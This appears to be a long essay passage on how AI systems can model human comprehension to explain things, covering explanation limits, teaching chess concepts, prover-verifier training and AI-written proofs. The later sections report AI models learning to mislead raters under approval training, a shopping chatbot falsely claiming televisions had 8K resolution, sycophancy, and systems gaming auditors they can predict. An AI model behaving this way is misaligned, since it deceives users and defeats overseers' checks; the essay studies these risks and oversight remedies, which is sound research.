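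Version A sounds scientific but leaves out what the 95% is a share of. Version B includes the comparison and a limitation. Suppose 60% of readers prefer version A, but only 30% of its readers can answer a question about a new town, compared with 75% of version B's readers. Training on preferences would then make explanations like version A more probable, while training on correct answers would favour those like version B.

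These percentages are invented, but the direction is plausible. Cruz and Lombrozo, who didn't test any models, warn that language models could come to include jargon by default if they pick up on what people find satisfying. Readers can also prefer the text they understand better. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other fields favoured a language model's simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. They may well have been right, but their judgments would look the same if they were wrong.

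Training on satisfaction also damages the reader model. If the system treats a high rating as a correct answer, its estimate for the adult who misreads the headline rises from 0.40 to 0.75, and it moves on to the next topic. Over thousands of readers, it will learn that "95% effective" is easy for adults. More ratings won't correct this, because the readers who misunderstood were satisfied too. The system will have unintentionally learned to convince people instead of informing them.

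If a system is trained on how well readers answer a question about a town of 10,000, it can learn to put "about 10 people in a town of 10,000" into every explanation, and readers will get the question right without understanding why. Developers therefore need to hold back some questions during training, change the numbers, and include questions that the text can't answer, such as whether the vaccine still works after five years.

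A newspaper can estimate how many people misread an article by testing a sample of its readers. If 100,000 people read the article, the newspaper could show one question to 1 in every 100. With 1,000 answers and a true misreading rate of 15%, the estimate would usually be within about 2 percentage points of that. Many readers will ignore the question, though, and those who answer are probably more careful than the rest, so the true rate is likely to be higher than the measured one.

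## Explaining what no reader could follow in full

When a system simplifies a news story, a patient reader can still look up the details it leaves out. For some subjects, no reader could follow a complete account, because it would be too long to read or would rely on concepts that nobody has. A better model of the reader won't solve either problem. The system has to decide how much to explain and what the reader should be able to do afterwards: predict what will happen, check an answer, use it in further work, or only trust it.

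### Too long to read

The behaviour of a large AI system is one such subject. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, call an explanation completely faithful if someone could use it to calculate the probability of every answer the system might give. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, meet this standard when combined with the code to run them. But a small model with 7 billion weights, at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. A person reading English day and night at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights at that rate would take about 14 years.

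To find out how much shorter a faithful explanation could be, Suzuki and Wang use surprisal. Take a question and a good answer to it. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the system's probabilities, and a standard coding method then lets them write the answer in about as many bits as its surprisal. The explanation and this code together are a recipe for getting from the question to the answer, and they can't be shorter than the shortest possible recipe. Leaving out a logarithmic term and a constant,

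length of explanation + surprisal of answer ≥ length of shortest recipe for the answer

Computer scientists call the right-hand side the Kolmogorov complexity of the answer given the question. A good system assigns low surprisal to good answers, so if those answers are complicated, the explanation has to be long. For example, if the shortest recipe takes 10,000 bits and the answer's surprisal is 1,000 bits, the explanation needs about 9,000 bits, or 1,300 characters of plain text.

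That is less than a page, and the limit is generally much weaker than the comparison with 56 billion bits suggests. One possible recipe is to write the answer out, so the right-hand side is never much larger than the answer. For a one-page answer, the inequality can't require more than about a page of explanation. It becomes a serious obstacle only when the answers are very long, such as a large computer program or a book-length proof. The constant also depends on the rules for interpreting the explanation. Rules that already contain a lot of knowledge allow a shorter explanation, just as a statistician needs fewer words about the vaccine trial than most readers do.

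Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. Their theorem doesn't cover these partial explanations, and they leave to future work the question of how faithful a short explanation can be.

### Concepts that don't match

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a different obstacle: an AI system loses information when it translates its understanding into a person's terms. He imagines a person and a system that predict the same observations, such as a video, using different models of the world. To answer the person's question, the system should work out what is happening in its own terms and translate this into the person's. If only the system's model includes bacteria, the person can learn that Alice is sick, but sickness will seem random. If the person's model also lacks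 the concept of sickness, Alice's coughing is just noise. Christiano adds that real people are more flexible, and could at least form the idea that something odd is making Alice cough.

A system might also learn to skip the translation by predicting what the person would observe and giving the answer the person would reach from those observations. Christiano worries that training may favour this shortcut, because the translation could be complicated to learn. Both methods give the same answers until the observations are misleading, for instance because someone has hacked the camera.

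He is less worried about the lost information. He tentatively thinks that events people can't understand only matter to them through consequences they can understand. Suppose tiny machines are subtly biasing people's decisions. People who have no idea how the machines work can still ask whether something is biasing them, and in which direction. Asking only helps if the system answers honestly.

When a system's explanation relies on concepts the reader lacks, it can translate the explanation into concepts the reader already has or teach the new ones. For example, it could tell someone without the concept of sickness that Alice will cough for about a week. That prediction is useful, but it doesn't suggest that Bob, who sits next to her, may start coughing too. Explaining infection would take much longer, but the person could then predict Bob's cough and think of opening a window. Translation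 makes more sense for a single urgent decision, while teaching is better for a subject that will keep coming up.

The mismatch is often partial. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network. A system can therefore learn some of the same concepts as people without training on human examples.

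### A simpler model alongside the real one

Developers can give users a separate, simpler model that explains a system, instead of translating each answer individually. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, recommend this when the system is too complex for its users to follow. The complex system still produces the results, while people explore the simpler model to see how changing the input would change the output. The developers have to state which cases the simpler model covers, what it assumes and how much disagreement with the real system they accept.

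Software of this kind already exists. LIME fits a simple model to the cases close to a single prediction, so its explanation applies only to those cases. Microsoft's MimicExplainer trains a simple model to reproduce a complex one's predictions in general.

The average agreement between the two models can be misleading. Suppose a hospital uses a complex model to predict which pneumonia patients are likely to die, and explains the model with a short decision tree. If 500 of its 10,000 patients have asthma, the tree could disagree with the model on all 500 and still agree on 95% of patients. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend checking relevant groups and borderline cases separately, and telling users where the explanation is unreliable.

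A tree that matched the model's prediction for every patient could still mislead doctors about the disease. In the real case that Weld and Bansal describe, the model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and a faithful tree would contain the same error. For claims about the world, Zhu and colleagues require evidence that doesn't come from the model.

With a good explanatory model, users can predict what the system will do within the stated scope, and may notice when a prediction looks odd. They can't use it to check an individual result, because the explanatory model may differ from the system's own model in that case. Zhu and colleagues tested their proposals only by working through hypothetical examples. They advise using a simple model for the task itself if it performs well enough, because then there is no second model to keep up to date.

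### Teaching grandmasters new chess ideas

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts also used AlphaZero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for patterns in its network's activity that accompany a planned sequence of moves. They kept a pattern if it passed two tests:

- It had to be new, so they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games and kept patterns with information found only in the first.
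- It had to be teachable, so they checked whether another AI system that lacked the concept could learn it from examples and use it.

The researchers had no names or definitions for these concepts, so they taught the concepts through chess positions. In one position, most players would continue their attack near the enemy king by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

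Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each first tried to solve four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried four new positions for each concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of positions.

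| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four players improved, although the last improved by only one position. The new positions may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's calculations, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. The players might also have learned to guess AlphaZero's moves without understanding the reasons for them.

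Their comments suggest that at least some of them did understand. One grandmaster had chosen a natural developing move with a bishop. After seeing the program's calculations, the grandmaster explained that AlphaZero's more provocative bishop move tempts Black into advancing a pawn, which White can later attack. This player solved none of the four positions for that concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones after it.

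Players didn't learn another concept, which was to value space and active pieces above extra material and king safety. This goes against what chess players learn early on. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first positions but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else, possibly because they trusted their old habits more.

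If the lessons worked, the grandmasters can use the new ideas in positions they haven't seen before, which is comprehension in the strict sense. They may not be able to pass the ideas on, because nobody has put them into words. Schut and colleagues could only relate the concepts to familiar ones, such as gaining space. The method also relied on some of the strongest players in the world to generalise from four examples, and a club player would probably need much more help. The teachability test used an AI system as a simulated student, and Schut and colleagues warn that teaching it may differ from teaching people.

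### Training a model to write solutions people can check

A less ambitious goal is for people to be able to check an answer, even if they could never have produced it. Computer scientists have studied this since the 1980s, asking how a weak verifier can test the claims of a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. In 2021, Anil and colleagues turned the idea into a training game for neural networks and tried it on toy problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues later used the game at OpenAI to train models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

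The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

The game adds a second, much smaller model, the verifier, and repeats two steps:

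1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples that the larger model wrote before the game began and in earlier rounds.
2. The larger model, the prover, learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

In its sneaky role, the prover keeps producing errors that the current verifier misses, so the verifier has to look for real mistakes. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that even a stricter verifier will accept. When the researchers changed the reward to put correctness ahead of convincing the verifier, training worked less well. They suspect the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

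Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people became faster and better at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and far more of them were correct. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest a model might avoid this tax by reasoning in whatever way works best and then writing a separate proof for people to check.

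The verifier is a simulated reader, and the game worked only when its ability was in the right range. Verifiers with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power gave similar results. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of that power, training was unstable and the prover stayed weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues aren't certain that size caused these failures, since different training settings might have fixed them.

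This training makes a model's solutions quick for a person to check, but checking one may not teach the person how to solve the next problem. The evidence comes from school mathematics, where the researchers had an answer key for every problem. In a pilot study with design flaws, people found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds.

In 2026 OpenAI's models moved on to research problems, for which no answer key exists. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems. On 8 September the company announced a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is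 not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thinks it could become useful after serious rewriting.

### Proofs that only a computer has checked

Mathematicians can be confident in a proof they can't follow if a computer has checked it. They use languages such as Lean, in which a proof is a program and the computer confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Human checking has failed on long proofs. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

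A successful check establishes that a statement is true, but may not help anyone see why. For example, two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b), which is also even. Someone who follows this argument can see that it also works for multiples of three, which they couldn't learn from knowing only that Lean accepted a proof about even numbers.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each. A mathematician who read one manuscript a week would need nearly 14 years to finish. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main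 results had a Lean version. Its title gives a lower number because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, when someone found a sign error. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

Mathematicians' first difficulty was deciding what to read. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a critic of the release, complains in *Slopocalypse* that the collection was badly disorganised. After scrolling through long lists and trying a couple of papers, he realised he had seen only a fraction of the collection. He was relying on social media to learn which results mattered and which proofs were wrong. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted didn't endorse the findings.

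A Lean version doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In a study that also appeared on 6 October, Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues showed that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the written argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. So a mathematician who works through the 166 pages may be studying an argument that no computer has checked. Even when the code matches the written argument, someone has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same thing as the theorem in the paper.

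If that statement is right, mathematicians can use the theorem in their own work without understanding its proof. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, is mathematically sound, but mathematicians can do much less with that claim. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it, so everyone else can only trust them or wait.

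Some work to make the results readable has begun. A person edited the manuscript about the Riemann zeta function for readability, and OpenAI says it will fund workshops on understanding the major results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that the company plans to improve the writing in future releases. But when leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, many still criticised AI companies for publishing nearly impenetrable papers.

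Formal proof could make it easier to train models to write more clearly. Kirchner and colleagues needed an answer key to reward correct solutions, but Lean can check a proof of a problem that nobody has solved. A model could find a proof that Lean accepts, then rewrite it for people, with each step of the readable version linked to the code that proves it. Mathematicians could check those links a few at a time, which would guard against the mismatch that Hansen's team found. They could test the rewrite by trying to use the proof's method on a related problem.

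## How a model of human comprehension can be used to mislead

A mathematician who checks a few steps of a long proof has to assume that the other steps are just as sound. If the system that wrote the proof can predict which steps she will check, those steps could be correct and the rest wrong.

Any reader model contains information that can be used to mislead. Suppose a model predicts that 90% of adults won't notice if an article about a vaccine omits the caveat that the trial lasted only several months. A system built to inform readers would include the caveat for that reason, while a system built to sell the vaccine could use the same prediction to justify leaving it out. Both systems predict what readers will believe after each version of the article, and they differ only in which version they pick. A more accurate reader model would help both. Readers can't count on noticing the omission,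 because people often feel they understand something when they don't.

### Auditing a system that can predict its auditor

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that developers of very capable AI should be cautious about human models. A human model is any part of a system that predicts how people think, judge or respond, which includes a reader model.

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a system that designs a public transport network for a new city. The developers first test it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the system had no human model, because it would then have information about transport but not about what impresses people, so a design that looked good would be more likely to be good. A system with a human model may have designed the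 network partly to impress the people judging it, like a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the subject.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that 20 out of 100 designs are good, and that the developers approve 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 16 good designs and 8 bad ones, so

P(good, given that it looks good) = 16 / (16 + 8) ≈ 0.67

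Now suppose the system can predict what the developers overlook, and this raises their approval of bad designs from 10% to 60%. They approve 48 bad designs instead of 8:

P(good, given that it looks good) = 16 / (16 + 48) = 0.25

The developers would do almost as well by picking a design at random. They may not realise this, because they now approve 64 designs instead of 24 and could easily take that for progress.

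Knowledge of the judges produces the jump to 60% only if the system's training also favoured designs that win approval. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that every system is under some weaker pressure to win approval. When developers reject a flawed design and fix the system that produced it, they tend to keep versions whose flaws they can't see. But this selection happens only between versions, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval all the time.

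A model of humans might also improve the designs, since the passengers are people. To make up for the weaker audit, it would have to triple the share of good designs, from 20% to 60%. A design that looks good would then again be good with probability 0.67, even with 60% of the bad ones getting through.

### Whether to avoid human models

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs, because "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A system that can predict people's mistakes needs little more to exploit them, so a small error in its goals could do great harm. In their toy example, a bug that reverses the sign of the system's objective would be much worse in a system that optimises for human preferences than in one that solves abstract puzzles.

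Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human models are hard to avoid. Developers can hardly specify a useful transport network without describing what people want, and explicit specifications usually leave out something that matters. Even a puzzle contains information about the people who set it. Systems with human models may also perform best on many tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive, and mainly ask for more practical work on systems without human models.

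A system whose job is to explain things needs a model of human comprehension. The argument for doing without one applies better to a system that designs transport networks or solves physics problems and leaves the explaining to something else.

In 2021 Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, discussed the idea of keeping human models out of AI systems with Garrabrant and gave the main argument against it. People can make a system safer by supervising how it reasons as well as what it produces. But a system that gets feedback on its reasoning will learn about the people who give the feedback. Developers who want to keep human models out would therefore have to judge the system only by its results, and its reasoning might develop in ways that nobody understands.

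By then Garrabrant was worried mainly for a different reason. He thought overseers might learn to tell from a system's internal workings whether it was reasoning about physics or about people, but he saw little hope of telling whether a system that reasons about people is helping or manipulating them. If he was right, developers could enforce a ban on all reasoning about people more easily than a ban on manipulation.

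Shah and Garrabrant both thought that modelling people makes manipulation harder to detect, and that some tasks require much more modelling than others. Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. He also thought a plan with no human models was unlikely to work, and Garrabrant didn't claim otherwise. They disagreed mainly about how well oversight can work. Shah was fairly optimistic and wouldn't have put resources into avoiding human models. Garrabrant was pessimistic and wanted researchers to explore approaches both with and without human models, because the two carry different risks.

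### Telling explanation from manipulation

Overseers can only detect manipulation if they can say how it differs from explanation. In *how much can value learning be disentangled*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that there is no clear boundary between the two. A well-meaning expert simplifies, leaves out details and emphasises whatever helps the listener, and a clever manipulator uses the same techniques. Requiring honesty about the facts doesn't distinguish manipulation from explanation, because people can mislead using only true statements, or even the whole truth if they choose the order in which they present it.

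For example, an article could truthfully report that a vaccine prevented 95% of illnesses, or that it lowered the risk of illness by less than one percentage point. A system would choose the first figure to encourage readers to get vaccinated and the second to discourage them.

The only difference Armstrong finds between explanation and manipulation is whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. But developers who reward a system for improving understanding are rewarding it for producing a particular state of mind, which is also what a manipulator tries to do. One commenter objected that this would make teachers manipulators, and added that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so where people draw the line depends partly on their values.

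Another suggestion is to test whether the listener can make better predictions afterwards. This would expose many false impressions, but another commenter gave an example in which someone's beliefs become more accurate and her decision gets worse. Suppose she expects option A to pay 1 and option B to pay 2, when they really pay 0.50 and 0.67. She overestimates both but correctly chooses B. An adviser then gives her a lot of true evidence about B and none about A. Her estimate for B falls to the correct 0.67, so she switches to A, which pays less.

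If the adviser did this on purpose, the commenter would call it manipulation. Testing the listener only on B would show an improvement, but also testing whether they know which option pays more would reveal the harm. The test therefore has to cover the decision the listener faces as well as the facts the adviser chose to present.

Armstrong thinks partial remedies are possible. Developers can ban the most manipulative practices even without a complete definition of manipulation, and a system whose values are close to people's will have less reason to manipulate them.

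### What happens when developers train on approval

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. They collect people's ratings of answers, train a separate reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to score highly. The reward model is a model of human judgment, and the language model can earn reward by exploiting any weakness it shares with the raters.

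*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program. The table shows how their judgments changed after the models were trained on different stand-ins for human approval. The last two columns cover only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

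| Task | Stand-in for approval | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so the models had mostly become more persuasive. The judges spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the original models' outputs, or slightly longer, so they hadn't become careless. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the original reward seems to have caused the problem.

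Another result supports Garrabrant's pessimism about oversight. Earlier researchers had built a detector that identified faulty programs from a model's internal activity, and it worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write such programs. A similar detector did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. However, this was only one type of detector, the models were small even by 2024 standards, and judges with more time might have caught more of the errors.

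In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with chatbots that give shopping advice. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. A chatbot trained on ratings given at the end of each conversation claimed that two of them did. As training continued, simulated customers gave higher ratings while the real value of their purchases fell.

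*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering. It also cites evidence that human raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs. However, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most evidence that training on human ratings strengthens flattery is observational, and often doesn't show whether the reward, the training method or a combination of the two is responsible.

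### Rewarding comprehension instead of approval

If approval is the wrong thing to reward, the obvious alternative for an explanation is comprehension. Armstrong proposed a way to do this in *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), using one AI as an explainer and another as an examiner:

1. Developers assemble an enormous set of yes-or-no questions. Before the evidence comes in, each is about equally likely to have either answer. The set also includes the opposite of every question, so a person can't do well by always answering "no".
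2. The explainer receives the evidence and discusses it with a person, without knowing which question will come up.
3. The person sometimes gets a surprise exam, consisting of one randomly chosen question. The examiner puts the question into plain words, but it has no access to the new evidence or the conversation, so it can't give away the answer.
4. Both AIs earn a reward if the person answers correctly.

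There are far too many questions for the explainer to teach the person a list of answers. But a commenter suggested that it could have the person memorise a code, which the examiner would then use to phrase its questions. A question about blood proteins might become "Is the third object you memorised a warm colour?" The person could answer correctly without understanding the subject. Armstrong accepted that this might work, though he thought it would be fragile. Another commenter doubted that many subjects have questions that a computer can generate in bulk and people can understand.

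Liang and colleagues still used ratings, but their simulated customers rated the chatbot only after finding out what they had bought. Training on these ratings raised both satisfaction and the real value of the purchases, and a study with human participants also found improvements in both. The simulated outcomes could be inaccurate, but the errors didn't depend on what the chatbot had told the customer, so raising false hopes didn't improve its ratings. For the vaccine article, a newspaper could ask for ratings after telling readers that about 10 people would fall ill in the vaccinated town. A reader who had expected 500 might then give the article a lower rating.

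### Separating the reader model from the choice of content

Developers could also limit what the reader model can influence. One component, with no information about the reader, would take over the editor's job of listing the required facts and caveats. Another would use the reader model to choose the words, examples and order, but couldn't remove anything from the list. In the vaccine article, the system could then no longer omit the length of the trial just because it predicted that readers wouldn't notice it was missing.

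This would preserve some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want, but only if developers train the two components separately. If they also reward the fact-selecting component for readers' approval, it will learn to select facts that readers like, even without direct access to the reader model. The component that models the reader would also still control emphasis and order, which Armstrong argues are enough to mislead. A narrower reader model might reduce the risk further, if it works well enough.

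### Checks from outside

People can learn to distrust a misleading assistant if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model prompted to argue for a particular answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an assistant that was always right 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the first 38% of the time and the second 48%, so using the assistant did not by itself teach them to distrust it when it was wrong.

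The researchers chose difficult two-option questions on which a separate group had averaged 47%, about the same as guessing. People might do better on subjects they know. But most people who ask an AI for an explanation know little about the subject, and newspaper readers rarely find out later which articles misled them, so someone else has to check what they are told.

The check also has to measure something other than how convincing the output is. In the transport example, the developers approved 16 good designs and 48 bad ones. Suppose they then pilot each approved design, and 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones pass. That leaves about 14 good designs and 5 bad ones, so a design that passes is good with probability 0.75. This result holds only if the system's ability to predict its judges doesn't also help bad designs pass the pilot. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean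 meets this condition, because persuasive writing has no effect on it.

An AI judge is cheaper than a human one, but it may fail in the same way. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on wrong answers with and without an explanation. On average, they rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation, and 12.5 points less often when the explanation was deliberately persuasive. An explanation can therefore mislead a judge even if it isn't written to persuade. The results varied widely, and two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given explanations. Before a newsroom relies on an AI judge, it should test that judge on articles containing known errors backed by convincing explanations.

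## Whether the model can be narrow or must be general

A reader model that covers only vaccine trials would be little help to someone who wants to mislead voters about a tax, but it would also be little help to a newspaper when no vaccine trial is in the news. Whether a narrow model is good enough depends partly on what "narrow" means, and it could mean at least three things.

A model can be narrow in subject, if it predicts how well people understand medical news but not tax law. It can also be narrow in what it predicts about people, if it predicts which sentences they will misread but not what they fear or how they vote. Developers can also restrict how they use a model, for example by using it to flag confusing sentences for an editor but not to choose which facts the article includes. This kind of restriction doesn't change the model, so anyone with a copy could still use it for something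 else.

The argument for generality is mainly about subject, while the safety worries are mainly about the other two. A model that predicts comprehension in every subject, and nothing else about people, would partly satisfy both sides. But it could still be used to mislead readers, because it could predict which omissions they will overlook.

### Any fact may be the missing one

Suppose the article on the vaccine trial adds, "The vaccine must be stored at −70°C, so rural clinics will have to wait." To see why, a reader has to know that an ordinary freezer only reaches about −18°C. A model of what people know about vaccine trials would cover placebos and efficacy, but probably not freezer temperatures. Developers could add that fact, but they can't list every such fact in advance, because writers leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

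An early version of this argument appeared in an exchange that began in 2012. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that powerful AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which calculates a route and displays it for a person to use or ignore. Yudkowsky replied that such a tool would still have to explain its plans. He thought that translating a superhuman planner's thoughts "without any algorithms that reason internally about what humans understand" was conceivable but hard.

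Another of his examples suggests that the algorithms have to be general, though he doesn't say so in that remark. Two plans would both rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A system that doesn't know people value music may not mention this, and if it instead tries to list every effect, down to the changes in its own files, it will never finish. To explain things well, a system needs to know what people care about, as in this example, so it can choose which facts are worth telling. It also needs to know what they already know, as in the freezer example, so it can find the facts they lack.

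Karnofsky answered that ordinary software already deals with this problem. He couldn't have made sense of a printout of Google Maps' calculations, but he could follow the route on the map. This works because every answer is a route, so the designers could decide in advance how to present it to drivers, which nobody can do for whatever happens in the news.

In a later discussion, one alignment researcher argued that language models had weakened Yudkowsky's position, because GPT-3, from 2020, already seemed to model people well enough to pick out the lost music collection. A researcher on the other side accepted this for simple cases, but thought that understanding the consequences of engineering plans required much more. Language models learn about people from their training text, so they aren't evidence that a system can explain things without a human model. In practice, though, developers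 now get a broad human model by default and have to do extra work to get a narrow one.

How broad the model must be also depends on whether the reader can respond. In a forum discussion about explaining difficult ideas, one participant said that a teacher can step in when a student gets confused, while a written explanation has to be clear without that help. The other participant's first thought was to design a narrow AI teacher. He doubted it would do well, but thought a language model fine-tuned for teaching might. If the first participant is right, a tutor can manage with a cruder model of the reader than a newspaper can, because the tutor can correct its mistakes as it goes.

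### Predicting human chess moves

A narrow model's main practical advantage is that developers can test it thoroughly. A few hundred readers are enough to measure how people commonly misread "95% effective", whereas a general model that does well on vaccines may still fail on taxes. In studies by Hooshyar and colleagues and by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, specialised models also predicted pupils' answers better than language models did.

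Chess has one of the best-developed narrow models of human behaviour. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, which predicts the move that a person of a given skill will make. Chess websites already offered weaker opponents by limiting how far ahead a strong program calculates. To test whether this makes a program play more like a person, the researchers counted how often each program chose the same move as the person in positions from real games.

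Fifteen weakened versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. The stronger versions were generally better at predicting even weak players' moves. A weakened expert program doesn't make a beginner's mistakes. Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, matched up to 46% of human moves, but no version predicted moves much better at one skill level than at another.

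Maia uses the same kind of network as Leela but learns from human games:

1. The researchers sorted games from the website Lichess into nine groups by the players' rating, from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525. Each group contained 12 million games.
2. They trained a separate network on each group to predict the move that the person actually made, given the position and the six previous moves by each player.
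3. To make a prediction, they took the network's most probable move without calculating ahead. Calculating ahead makes chess programs strong, but it lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Maia matched between 46% and 53% of people's moves, and each network did best on players rated close to the level it had trained on. Maia also predicted people's serious mistakes better than Leela did, though both programs predicted good moves better than mistakes. A separate network predicted whether a player was about to blunder, defined as making a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and it did better than simpler methods. Predicting blunders is the closest equivalent in chess to predicting where a reader will get confused.

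The nine networks' predictions were inconsistent across skill levels. They might predict that players at one level would find the right move, slightly better players would miss it, and still better players would find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single model that takes both players' ratings as input. In a random sample of positions, the probability it gave the correct move rose steadily with skill in 27% of cases, compared with 1% for the original Maia. A tutor could use such predictions to work out which mistakes a student is likely to stop making next.

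The latest version, Maia-3, appeared in 2026. The table shows how often several models predicted the human move in fast games, as reported in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). Allie, an earlier model, treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text.

| Model | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Allie, calculating ahead | 355 million | 55.9% |
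| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Original Maia | 92 million | 51.6% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicted human chess moves better than Maia-2, which was built only for that task. The comparison is a little unfair to Maia-2, which was given only the current position and had trained on slower games, while GPT-3.5 was also given the earlier moves of each game. The smallest Maia-3, which was given the recent moves, predicted better than GPT-3.5 with 1/35,000 as many parameters. Specialisation therefore seems to help, at least compared with a language model that is now several years old.

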